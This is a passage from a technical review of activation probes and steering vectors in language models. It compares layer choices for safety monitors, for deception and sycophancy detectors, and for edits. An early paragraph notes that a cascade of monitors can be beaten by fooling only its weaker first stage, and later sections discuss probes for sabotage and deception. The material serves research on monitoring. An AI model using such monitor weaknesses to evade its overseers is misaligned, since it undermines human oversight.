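The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined tokens. A probe on the average activation over the whole prompt performed worse than the smallest text classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. A probe with the same weights worked much better when it scored each token, took a running average of the scores and used the highest value of that average.

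Using either monitor as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. But if the first stage wrongly clears a prompt, the stronger second stage never checks it, so an attacker only needs to fool the weaker monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warn that probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

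### Choosing tokens and layers together

Developers usually decide in advance which layer and which tokens a monitor will read. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) let the monitor learn this from examples. At each layer, it combines the activations of all tokens into one vector. It then combines the vectors from all layers into one, which a linear classifier uses to make the decision.

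They tried three ways of combining the vectors. The simplest takes the average or the maximum. The second learns a direction w, scores each vector x as tanh(w·x), and takes an average weighted by the softmax of these scores. The third is a small self-attention network, in which each vector can affect how the others count. The results below are F1 scores (out of 100), which balance the share of harmful prompts a monitor catches against the share of its alarms that are correct.

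| Monitor | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the first output token | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| All layers, simple average or maximum | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| All layers, learned weights | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| All layers, self-attention | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Separate text classifier | 88.9 | 82.2 |

Combining every hidden layer with a simple average or maximum gave worse results than using the model's scores for its first output token. Combining the layers with learned weights gave better results than those scores. This monitor had fewer trainable parameters than the output monitor (0.10 million against 0.13 million), so its size does not explain the improvement. The self-attention version has 35 million parameters, which may explain part of its lead.

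These monitors are also fast. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B took 26 milliseconds per prompt without a monitor, 31 with a monitor that used learned weights and 40 with one that used self-attention. Screening the prompt first with a separate model of 8 billion parameters raised the total to 123. But the monitors are less accurate on unfamiliar data. A self-attention monitor trained on WildGuardMix scored 72.9 on ToxicChat, compared with 84.5 for one trained on ToxicChat itself.

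Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude from the monitor's learned weights that safety information is spread across many layers. The monitor gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28 for prompts it classed as toxic, and no single layer dominated. Part of this spread comes from the design, because tanh lies between −1 and 1 and so no layer can receive more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. The experiments also don't test a monitor that reads only the best single layer, so they do not show that reading all layers is better.

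### Confident errors

Another useful signal in the output is the model's confidence. When even the most likely token has a low probability, that token is more likely to be wrong. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, asks whether a linear probe on a middle layer can find the errors that this signal misses.

The study measures how well the probe's score tracks the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. In the smallest GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.51, but it fell to 0.29 after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of the activation. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, so most of what the probes picked up was already available from the output. A further control, which removed whatever a small network could predict from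 the final layer, left a correlation of 0.10 in GPT-2.

The remaining correlation varies widely between models. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, the correlation after the first controls was about 0.10 for models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 for the rest. The gap remained when other layers and nonlinear probes were tried. One of the low-correlation models, with 1.4 billion parameters, had reached 0.31 early in training but lost most of that later, even as its predictions kept improving.

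Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same width, but their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09. Architecture therefore does not fully explain the results, despite the paper's title, and a developer has to test each model before relying on such a probe.

The practical benefit is small. Carmichael let the probe and the confidence monitor each flag 20% of cases. On three question-answering tasks with three models, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed usually made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. But any second monitor will catch some errors that the first one misses. In ordinary text prediction with the smallest GPT-2, the probe caught an additional 14.9% of all errors, while flagging tokens at random would have caught an additional 13.0%. When each monitor flagged 10%, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%. The question-answering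 tasks have no such baseline. On fluent falsehoods, where a warning would be most useful, the probe was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57.

### One layer or all of them?

A monitor that reads one layer has fewer numbers to record, fewer weights to fit and less for an outsider to check than one that reads several, but the right layer is hard to find. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, and the best layer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B, 59% through GPT-2 XL and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. A rule such as "use the middle layer" would therefore fail on some models.

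A monitor that reads all layers avoids having to choose one. This can help, even though it adds no information, because one useful feature may be easy to read at an early layer and another only at a late one. In Anthropic's tests on past jailbreaks, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers always let through more. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model needs an outside tool to answer a question. In all six models, the AUROC of a probe on all layers was between 0.024 and 0.033 higher than that of the better of two single-layer probes, one on the middle layer and one on the last. The best single layer may have been a different one, though.

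The advantage of reading all layers disappears when the comparison is with a stronger single layer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared linear probes on all layers with linear probes on a single layer 80% of the way through the model. The AUROC for detecting unsafe exchanges was 0.961 for all layers and 0.965 for the single layer on one dataset, and 0.892 and 0.886 on another. When the probe was a small neural network, reading all layers was clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.847 against 0.925 on the first dataset and 0.729 against 0.835 on the second.

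In principle, a probe on all layers can always do at least as well as a probe on one of them, because it could give every other layer a weight of zero. If it does worse in practice, the cause must be how it was fitted. Bakker and Louizos had only 600 training examples per dataset, so a flexible probe with tens of thousands of inputs could easily have learned accidental patterns. They suggest that the probe may have needed different safeguards against this, but they did not test that explanation.

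Some developers read several layers of the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, to detect sabotage and deception. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Using activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the oracles' score by 0.025. Supplying five neighbouring layers together raised it further but could lengthen training.

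The evidence favours reading all layers with a linear probe when labelled examples are plentiful, and reading a single layer chosen on held-out data when they are scarce. This choice may matter less than the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a 2026 comparison of 2,000 deception probes, found that the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the layer, the training data or the method of combining tokens.

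## Is the layer that reads a concept best also the layer to edit?

Developers have good reason not to assume that the layer where a probe works best is also the best layer for steering the model. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tested three models and found that the best layers for reading and for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart. However, its headline figure, a 26-fold difference in effect, comes from an unequal comparison, and in some other experiments the two layers nearly coincide.

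### Emotions in three multimodal models

The three models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, process text, sound and images in one residual stream. The researchers assembled 375 samples expressing anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness, with 25 for each emotion in each medium. They averaged each sample's activations over its tokens and trained linear probes at every layer. In Qwen, the main model, a layer's reading score is how well probes trained on sound or images recognise emotions in text. These probes were right about 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes trained on text might have a different best layer.

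To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average activation for neutral samples from the average for an emotion. They removed the two directions along which the samples varied most from this difference, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered neutral prompts. The added vector was 12% as long as the activation, which makes layers comparable. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer expressed the emotion, and the steering effect is the rise in this probability. As a control, the researchers added a vector of the same length in a random direction.

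Steering Qwen at each of its 28 layers in turn produced 16,800 answers. Edits near either end of the network had almost no effect. The best layer was 18 for joy (a rise of 0.194), 17 for anger (0.079) and 20 for sadness (0.040). The table gives the best layers for the emotions combined, with layers counted from 0.

| Model | Layers | Best to read | Best to steer | Correlation of the two scores across layers |
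|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best steering layers lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the models, while the best reading layers range from 29% to 100%. Three layers chosen at random would fall within a range as narrow as the steering range about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence for the study's claim that this range is an architectural invariant. The evidence from MiniCPM is also weak, because steering it towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect. Its best steering layer may just be the one with the highest of many small, noisy values.

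### What the 26-fold gap compares

The headline figure comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers steered Qwen towards joy on 30 prompts.

| Layers edited | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

Dividing 0.549 by 0.021 gives 26, but this compares editing four layers with editing one. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about 7. The interval for layer 18 just includes zero and overlaps the interval for layer 27. Both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero. If that effect had been 0.05, which is well within its interval, the ratios would have been 11 and 3.

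In absolute terms, moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for 0.131 of the gap, and editing three more layers accounts for the other 0.397, or about three quarters. The study attributes the gap mainly to where the edit is made, but the experiment has no condition that edits four late layers, so it cannot show how much of the 0.397 depends on the layers' position.

An edit sometimes has to cover several layers to change a model's behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there. The effect vanished within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output. An edit at the best layer for reading may therefore fail only because it covers a single layer.

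The sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence that position matters, because it edits one layer at a time and uses 100 answers for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. But it is mostly evidence about joy. When GPT-5.5 judged the four-layer edits on 150 prompts, the rise was 0.246 for joy but only about 0.02 each for sadness and anger.

### Distant peaks on similar curves

The researchers decided in advance to count either of two results as a dissociation between reading and steering. One was a correlation below 0.30 between the two scores across layers, and the other was a distance of at least five layers between their peaks. All three models met only the second criterion. The correlations were positive, so layers that were better for reading also tended to be better for steering.

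The gap between the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering means little when performance on either task barely changes near its peak. Qwen's reading accuracy peaks at layer 27 but reaches 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering. A developer who chose the earliest layer to reach 95% of maximum reading accuracy would have picked the right layer to edit.

Bajwa and Poesio found an even flatter curve in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Their deception probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so its scores gave little basis for choosing among those layers. They chose layer 12, the earliest layer with the highest score, which was within the best block for steering, layers 11 to 15.

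The correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering also varies widely. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied speech recognisers that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They pushed the activations for one group towards those of a group with fewer errors and measured the change in the word error rate. For sex or gender in the Whisper model, the rank correlation was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for reading and 23 for steering. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for reading and 12 for steering.

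The two cases differ in both the model and the attribute, so they do not show which of these explains the different results. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second run, steering never lowered the error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, chance can easily change which layer comes out best.

### Is the last layer too late?

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* attributes its result to timing. The researchers applied the logit lens to Qwen in 90 runs, covering 30 prompts and three emotions. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary, but at layer 23 it jumped to first or second. In this analysis, steering peaked at layer 19, just before the probe's accuracy levelled off at layer 20. The paper proposes that an edit works best when the representation of the emotion is stable but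 the model has not yet settled on a word, because after that, pushing toward the emotion can no longer change the choice.

This order of events fits the explanation but does not test it. The researchers measured it only in Qwen, and the logit lens can miss a word that earlier layers store in a different format. The failure at layer 27 also has a simpler explanation. Layer 27 is the last layer, so an edit there goes straight to the output head, and no later layer can develop it into a different answer.

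The study turns the idea into a formula with two factors:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, last layer − L − τ)

The first factor is positive only if the probe's accuracy at the layer exceeds θ, and the second only if more than τ layers remain after the edit. For example, if the last layer is 27, θ is 0.54 and τ is 0, a probe with accuracy 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.64 at layer 26 gives products of 0.06 × 7 = 0.42 for layer 20 and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for layer 26. Layer 20 therefore scores higher for editing, although the probe is more accurate at layer 26.

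The researchers searched for the best θ and τ separately for each model. With those values, the formula gives layer 20 for Qwen, which matches the measured best, and layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured best was 15. This is modest support, because two adjustable constants had to match only one peak per model. For MiniCPM, the formula gives layer 10, nine layers before the measured best.

Changing the constants could not have solved this. The first factor is highest at the best reading layer, and the second never rises after that layer. The formula therefore never places the best steering layer after the best reading layer, but MiniCPM's best steering layer is later. The researchers suggest that the formula is missing a third factor, such as a minimum depth, specific to each model, before which edits have no effect.

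Results from Bajwa and Poesio also conflict with a fixed range for steering. For two of their three behaviours, recognising high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the best block to steer was layers 6 to 10, less than a third of the way through the model. The best layers for reading these behaviours were 20 and 19, respectively.

Part of this difference probably comes from how they measured steering. They edited the tokens of a transcript that did not show the behaviour, then asked the model whether it did. The score is

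(P* − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

where P is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". P₋ is its average for transcripts without the behaviour, P₊ for transcripts with it, and P* for the edited transcripts. A score of 1 means that the edit had as much effect as the real behaviour. The model answers at the end of the prompt, where Bajwa and Poesio did not edit. Attention in later layers therefore has to carry the change there, which puts late edits at a disadvantage. In the emotion experiments, the researchers also steered each new token as the model wrote it, so a late edit could act on the answer directly.

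### Different directions at the same layer

Even at a single layer, the direction that reads a concept best may not be the best one to add. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions from logistic regression and the difference of means. The table shows which direction had the highest AUROC on new kinds of data and which moved the model's own yes-or-no judgement most consistently towards the behaviour.

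| Behaviour | Best for detection (AUROC) | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average over tokens (0.722) | Difference of means |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average over tokens (0.774) | Difference of means |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression, learned token weights |

Steering scores could differ widely between methods. On deception transcripts like those used for training, the difference of means at strength +2 scored 1.53, while logistic regression with averaged tokens scored 0.13.

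Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the best direction for reading a concept might differ from the best direction for editing it. They multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the classes to get the Fisher discriminant, a direction meant to separate the classes as well as possible. Like logistic regression, it gives less weight to numbers that vary widely within a class. For the six activations in the worked example at the start of this report, the difference of means is (3, 2), but the discriminant points along (26, 11) because the second number varies more within a class. If the later layers respond only to the second number, a push of length 1 changes it by 0.55 along the difference of means and by 0.39 along the discriminant.

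Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two in three language models. They set the strength of each push so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means itself, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

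The pattern reverses for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's results, possibly because the sycophantic and honest replies share a template and usually differ only in the last word. Averaging over tokens therefore dilutes the difference, while learned weights can concentrate on that word. The difference of means at the last token was the best detector, but Bajwa and Poesio did not try steering with it.

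Bajwa and Poesio also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the steered model's written answers. On new data, the ratings for deception and high stakes changed little. For sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at strength +1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, but the steered model's own yes-or-no judgement moved in the wrong direction and its answers became much less coherent. Bajwa and Poesio used the model's judgement to choose which layers to steer, so those layers may not be the best for changing what it writes. They also tried to strengthen or reduce behaviours only in cases that did not show them, whereas an overseer would usually want to suppress a behaviour that is present.

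### Decodable but not causally effective

A direction is causally effective if changing the activation along it changes the model's behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, show that a direction can be decodable without being causally effective, and vice versa. They took the direction that separates a model's representations of text from those of images, and removed each activation's component along it while the model worked on text-only tasks.

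In Chameleon-7B, layer 5 was the most effective single layer to edit. Removing the direction there lowered accuracy on a task about following navigation instructions, such as "turn left", from 42.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 percentage points. The navigation task has yes-or-no questions, so a score far below 50% may mean that the edit also stopped the model from giving valid answers. A probe limited to the same direction separated the two tasks perfectly at layer 5.

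Layer 5 thus works well for both reading and editing, but the probe alone would not have identified it, since the same direction averaged 98% accuracy across layers 7 to 15. A probe on the whole activation scored 100% at every layer, because the two tasks use different words.

In other models, how well a direction distinguished the tasks did not match the effect of removing it. BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. At layer 27, the direction for its understanding path distinguished the two tasks 73% of the time, better than random directions, but removing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction distinguished the tasks only 54% of the time at layer 8, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing it across layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy on a task about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7% without harming a logic task.

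Activation patching can also succeed where steering fails. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered only 25% of questions about them correctly, although a probe identified the right person 90% of the time. Adding either the probe's direction or a difference-of-means direction corrected none of the model's 18 wrong answers at any strength.

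Replacing whole activations worked better. At layer 26, activations from correct donor sentences fixed errors 37 percentage points more often than activations from incorrect ones. Layer 26 is ten layers after the probe's best layer, and a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had the same gap. In two models without instruction tuning, the best layer for patching was at most two layers after the probe's best layer. But Lu and colleagues tested patching only from the probe's best layer onwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak. The benchmark also has only 48 sentences.

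Steering might still work on this task, because Lu and colleagues steered only at the layer where the probe did best. The probe may also have learned to recognise particular verbs. On sentences like the one about John, probes on the smaller models lost at least 30 percentage points of accuracy when tested on verbs absent from the training data. Adding a direction that means "the verb is *promised*" would not help a model that already represents the verb but makes the wrong inference from it.

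A probe can also falsely suggest that an edit has worked. When Bourrel and colleagues used a probe's direction to push recordings of men towards the female class at layer 4 of Wav2Vec2, a probe at the next layer classed 99.87% of them as female, up from 8% without the edit. But the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%, and by the last layer the probe's results were almost the same as without the edit. The study's largest reduction in error rate, from 11.96% to 11.27% on 36 recordings of Spanish speakers, came from an edit that moved only 47% of the recordings into the target class.

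### When reading accuracy can guide an edit

The best evidence that reading can guide editing comes from Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They measured the separation between two classes at each layer as the distance between their averages along the steering direction, divided by the standard deviation within each class. On multiple-choice questions testing five behaviours in three language models, steering at the layer with the greatest separation gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the greatest separation and keeping the best gave 97%. For longer answers, trying three layers gave a median between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to compute the direction.

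Separation has two likely advantages over probe accuracy. It measures the same direction that the developer will add, and it can keep rising after accuracy reaches 100%. But it is not fully reliable, since for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layer with the greatest separation lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82. Hundia and colleagues also tested only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out nearly all of the block of layers where Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy edits worked best in the same model.

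Reading scores therefore help a developer narrow the search for a layer when adding a concept along a difference-of-means direction, provided the scores differ clearly between layers. Even then, the last few layers are poor candidates, however well they read. The scores are much less useful for deciding which direction to remove, as the results for Qwen3-VL-8B show. They also don't help a developer choose between layers that read about equally well, which is a common situation. In each of Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the layer they had chosen in advance had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's. The developer then has to try edits at several layers and compare the model's answers.

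## How can the right layers to edit be found?

Testing an edit at every layer takes many runs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which layers will respond. In 2023 tests, knowing where a model stored a fact was almost no help in choosing the layer to edit, even though the most natural approach is to edit information where it is stored.

### Editing a fact where the model stores it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that locates a fact in a model. Researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. They run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then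 restore the saved activations at one site and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised)

If restoring a site raised the probability to 0.5, its tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once.

ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP, edits a layer chosen using average tracing results. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing results for a particular fact predict where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and replaced each with a false one, separately at each of nine layers. For example, one edit moved the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise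 possible.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of ROME's edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). But there was little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

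Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding causal tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing results and edit success had the clearest positive relationship in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer to a noised prompt.

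Tracing may not identify the right layers to edit, because it shows which activations carry a fact during a run, not which weights could change the answer. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Spain" and layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing will point to layer 15, but editing layer 6 to add 8 to the score for "Sweden" still changes the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They could not fully explain this, since later layers usually depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

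These experiments cover short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they change weights instead of steering activations. Localization can be more useful in other settings, such as robot models, where causal analysis has guided a more efficient design. Newer steering methods mostly try to predict at which layers adding a direction will change the output, rather than find where a concept is stored.

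### Layers where a direction classifies well

One approach is to edit the layers where the steering direction separates the two classes of examples. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) computes the difference between the class means at each layer, uses it to classify the same examples, and edits every layer where the F1 score exceeds 0.7. This requires no trial edits, only the activations already needed to compute the directions. The method also adjusts the strength of the edit at each token to keep the edited activation within the range typical of the target behaviour.

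The tests covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and used a score on which 1 means that steering corrects every unwanted answer. On seven classification and multiple-choice datasets, the method averaged 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the best competing method. The methods also set the steering strength differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of layers helped. On Gemma-2-2B, steering became less effective when the F1 threshold rose above about 0.8, probably because too few edits remained.

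*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) edits only the layers where the two classes' average scores along the direction have opposite signs. This rule would skip the layer in the worked example at the start of this report, because the average scores there, 18 and 5, are both positive, although far apart.

High probe accuracy can also be a misleading guide to where to steer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-2B for five kinds of prompt, and their accuracy was above 93% at every layer. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can find some direction that separates the classes at almost any layer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The gap was much smaller for arithmetic,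 where the increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

### Measuring the effect at every layer

The most direct method is to steer at each layer and measure what changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test question offers one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. B(α, ℓ) is the average probability of the matching answer when Raj adds the steering direction at layer ℓ with strength α.

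The first stage tests every layer at strengths of +1 and −1 and finds the layer with the largest difference between the two. The second stage tests nine layers centred on that one, at eight strengths between −2 and 2, and records the largest gain in each direction:

G⁺(ℓ) = max over α > 0 of [B(α, ℓ) − B(0, ℓ)]

G⁻(ℓ) = max over α < 0 of [B(0, ℓ) − B(α, ℓ)]

chosen layer = the ℓ that maximises G⁺(ℓ) + G⁻(ℓ)

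Suppose steering at layer 13 can raise the probability of a behaviour by 0.12 or lower it by 0.09, while steering at layer 15 can raise it by 0.17 or lower it by 0.02. Layer 13 ranks first under the formula, with a total of 0.21 against 0.19. But an overseer who only wants to strengthen the behaviour should choose layer 15, where the increase is larger. Overseers usually want to change a behaviour in one direction, so they should rank layers by the effect in that direction alone.

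For a model with 32 layers, the two stages require testing 118 combinations of layer and strength per behaviour, each on 68 to 300 questions. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. The average gain was nearly the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

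### Predicting the effect from the activations

A sweep becomes impractical when a developer wants to edit several layers together, because a model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three. To avoid it, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, give each layer a score and edit the layers that rank highest. They reuse the activations from which they computed the steering directions, so the method needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. The score is

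S = D + C

D, or discriminability, is the share of the variation along the steering direction that lies between the two classes rather than within them. C, or consistency, is the average cosine between the steering direction and the difference between the two examples in each pair. It equals 1 if all the differences point exactly the same way.

In the worked example, the harmful activations score 17, 23 and 14 and the harmless ones 2, 6 and 7, which gives a D of 0.82. If the activations form pairs in the order listed, the differences are (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −1). Their cosines with (3, 2) average 0.85, and adding this to D gives the layer a total score of about 1.7.

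In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) compared LayerNavigator with other methods on six personality traits, such as conscientiousness, in five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the directions from about 700 pairs of examples per trait and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the average probability (in percent) of the answer that matches the trait. Without steering, it was 75.3%.

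| How the layers were chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| D alone | 76.5 | 77.9 | 77.0 |
| LayerNavigator (D + C) | 77.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| TopoSteer | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| TopoSteer with equal lengths | 79.2 | 83.1 | 82.2 |

Choosing layers by discriminability alone did no better than choosing them at random. This conflicts with the finding of Hundia and colleagues, in the previous section, that separation between classes identifies good layers, because their measure ranks layers in essentially the same order as discriminability does. The two studies used different behaviours and models, so a developer can't assume that separation will identify good layers in a new case.

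Nguyen and colleagues' method, TopoSteer, treats each pair's difference as a point. It links all the points with the shortest possible network of lines and uses the network's total length as the layer's score, so a layer ranks highly if the differences vary widely from pair to pair. A second version first rescales all the differences to the same length, so that only their directions matter.

The first version beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, lost 7 and tied one. The version with equal lengths won 10, lost 4 and tied one, but most of its lead comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. With two layers, it scored 77.6 on that model, compared with 64.2 for LayerNavigator. On the other four models, it averaged 84.4, compared with 83.9 for LayerNavigator. The second version favours layers where the pairs point in different directions, whereas LayerNavigator's consistency term favours layers where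 they agree. Both methods beat random choice on average, so it remains unclear what makes a layer good for steering.

These scores may also save little time. W2S-Multi, a method that learns from trial edits which layers suit each prompt, took 15.9 minutes per model for all six traits and reached an average probability of 81.3%. The first version of TopoSteer took 8.4 minutes and reached 78.9%. The version of TopoSteer with equal lengths averages 81.5% in the same settings, but a developer would have to test both versions to know which to use.

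### Using the output head as a predictor

Billa's own method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, uses the logit lens. At each layer, it applies the output head and measures

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the head ranks the correct next token first

The developer then steers at the layer with the highest A. The reasoning is that the output head is roughly linear, so adding a direction d to an activation h changes the scores by about head(d):

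head(h + d) ≈ head(h) + head(d)

The edit should therefore work if head(d) gives the target token a high score, and A is high where the model already stores its answers in a format the head can decode. This approximation should be most accurate near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform d.

The method needs one run per prompt and one use of the output head per layer, which adds about 10% to the computation. Billa estimates that it takes about 30 times less computation than testing every layer of a 32-layer model. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, A was zero up to layer 19 and peaked at 0.69 at layer 23, which was also the best layer to steer. In four of the five kinds of prompt, the chosen layer gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For geography, the method picked the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, but excluding that layer corrected the choice.

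The much simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. It gave the same results for three kinds of prompt, and it achieved 92% of the best effect for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Both A and the steering effect rise with depth, which explains part of the correlation between them. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation across all five kinds of prompt was 0.51.

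The method improves more clearly on the common practice of steering at the middle layer. Billa added a direction from London towards Paris while Gemma-2-2B completed "Big Ben is located in". Adding it at layer 13, the middle layer, did not change the answer, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France".

The highest value of A can also show whether a concept is worth steering. Across 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as Europe and Asia, its rank correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the model. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with an A near zero hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 in three other models. Even and odd numbers were an exception in Gemma-2-2B. They had an A of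 0.27 but almost no response, because the steering direction did not point towards the word "odd".

Billa's best layers are late, while Raj's are mostly in the middle. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests, because Billa steers towards a specific next word and Raj towards a behaviour. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also reports that the effective layers depend strongly on the concept. A's definition also requires a single correct token. Refusal has no such token, so Billa instead measured how well the direction separated harmful from harmless requests.

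### Choosing attention heads

A developer can also edit only part of a layer. Each layer's attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 1,024 heads in total. ITI (inference-time intervention) ranks the heads by how accurately a linear probe can read a behaviour from each one. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear probe with a nonlinear model, in case a head encodes the behaviour in a form that a linear probe misses.

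For each head, Zhan and colleagues train a small network that compresses the activation into a sequence of eight codes, each chosen from a list of 32. The training encourages examples with the same label to have similar codes. Two further networks learn which sequences are typical of truthful answers and which of untruthful ones. Each answer's score is the difference between the log-probabilities these two networks give its sequence. Zhan and colleagues rank the heads by the AUROC of these scores on held-out examples, then steer the top heads, applying stronger steering to those with a higher AUROC.

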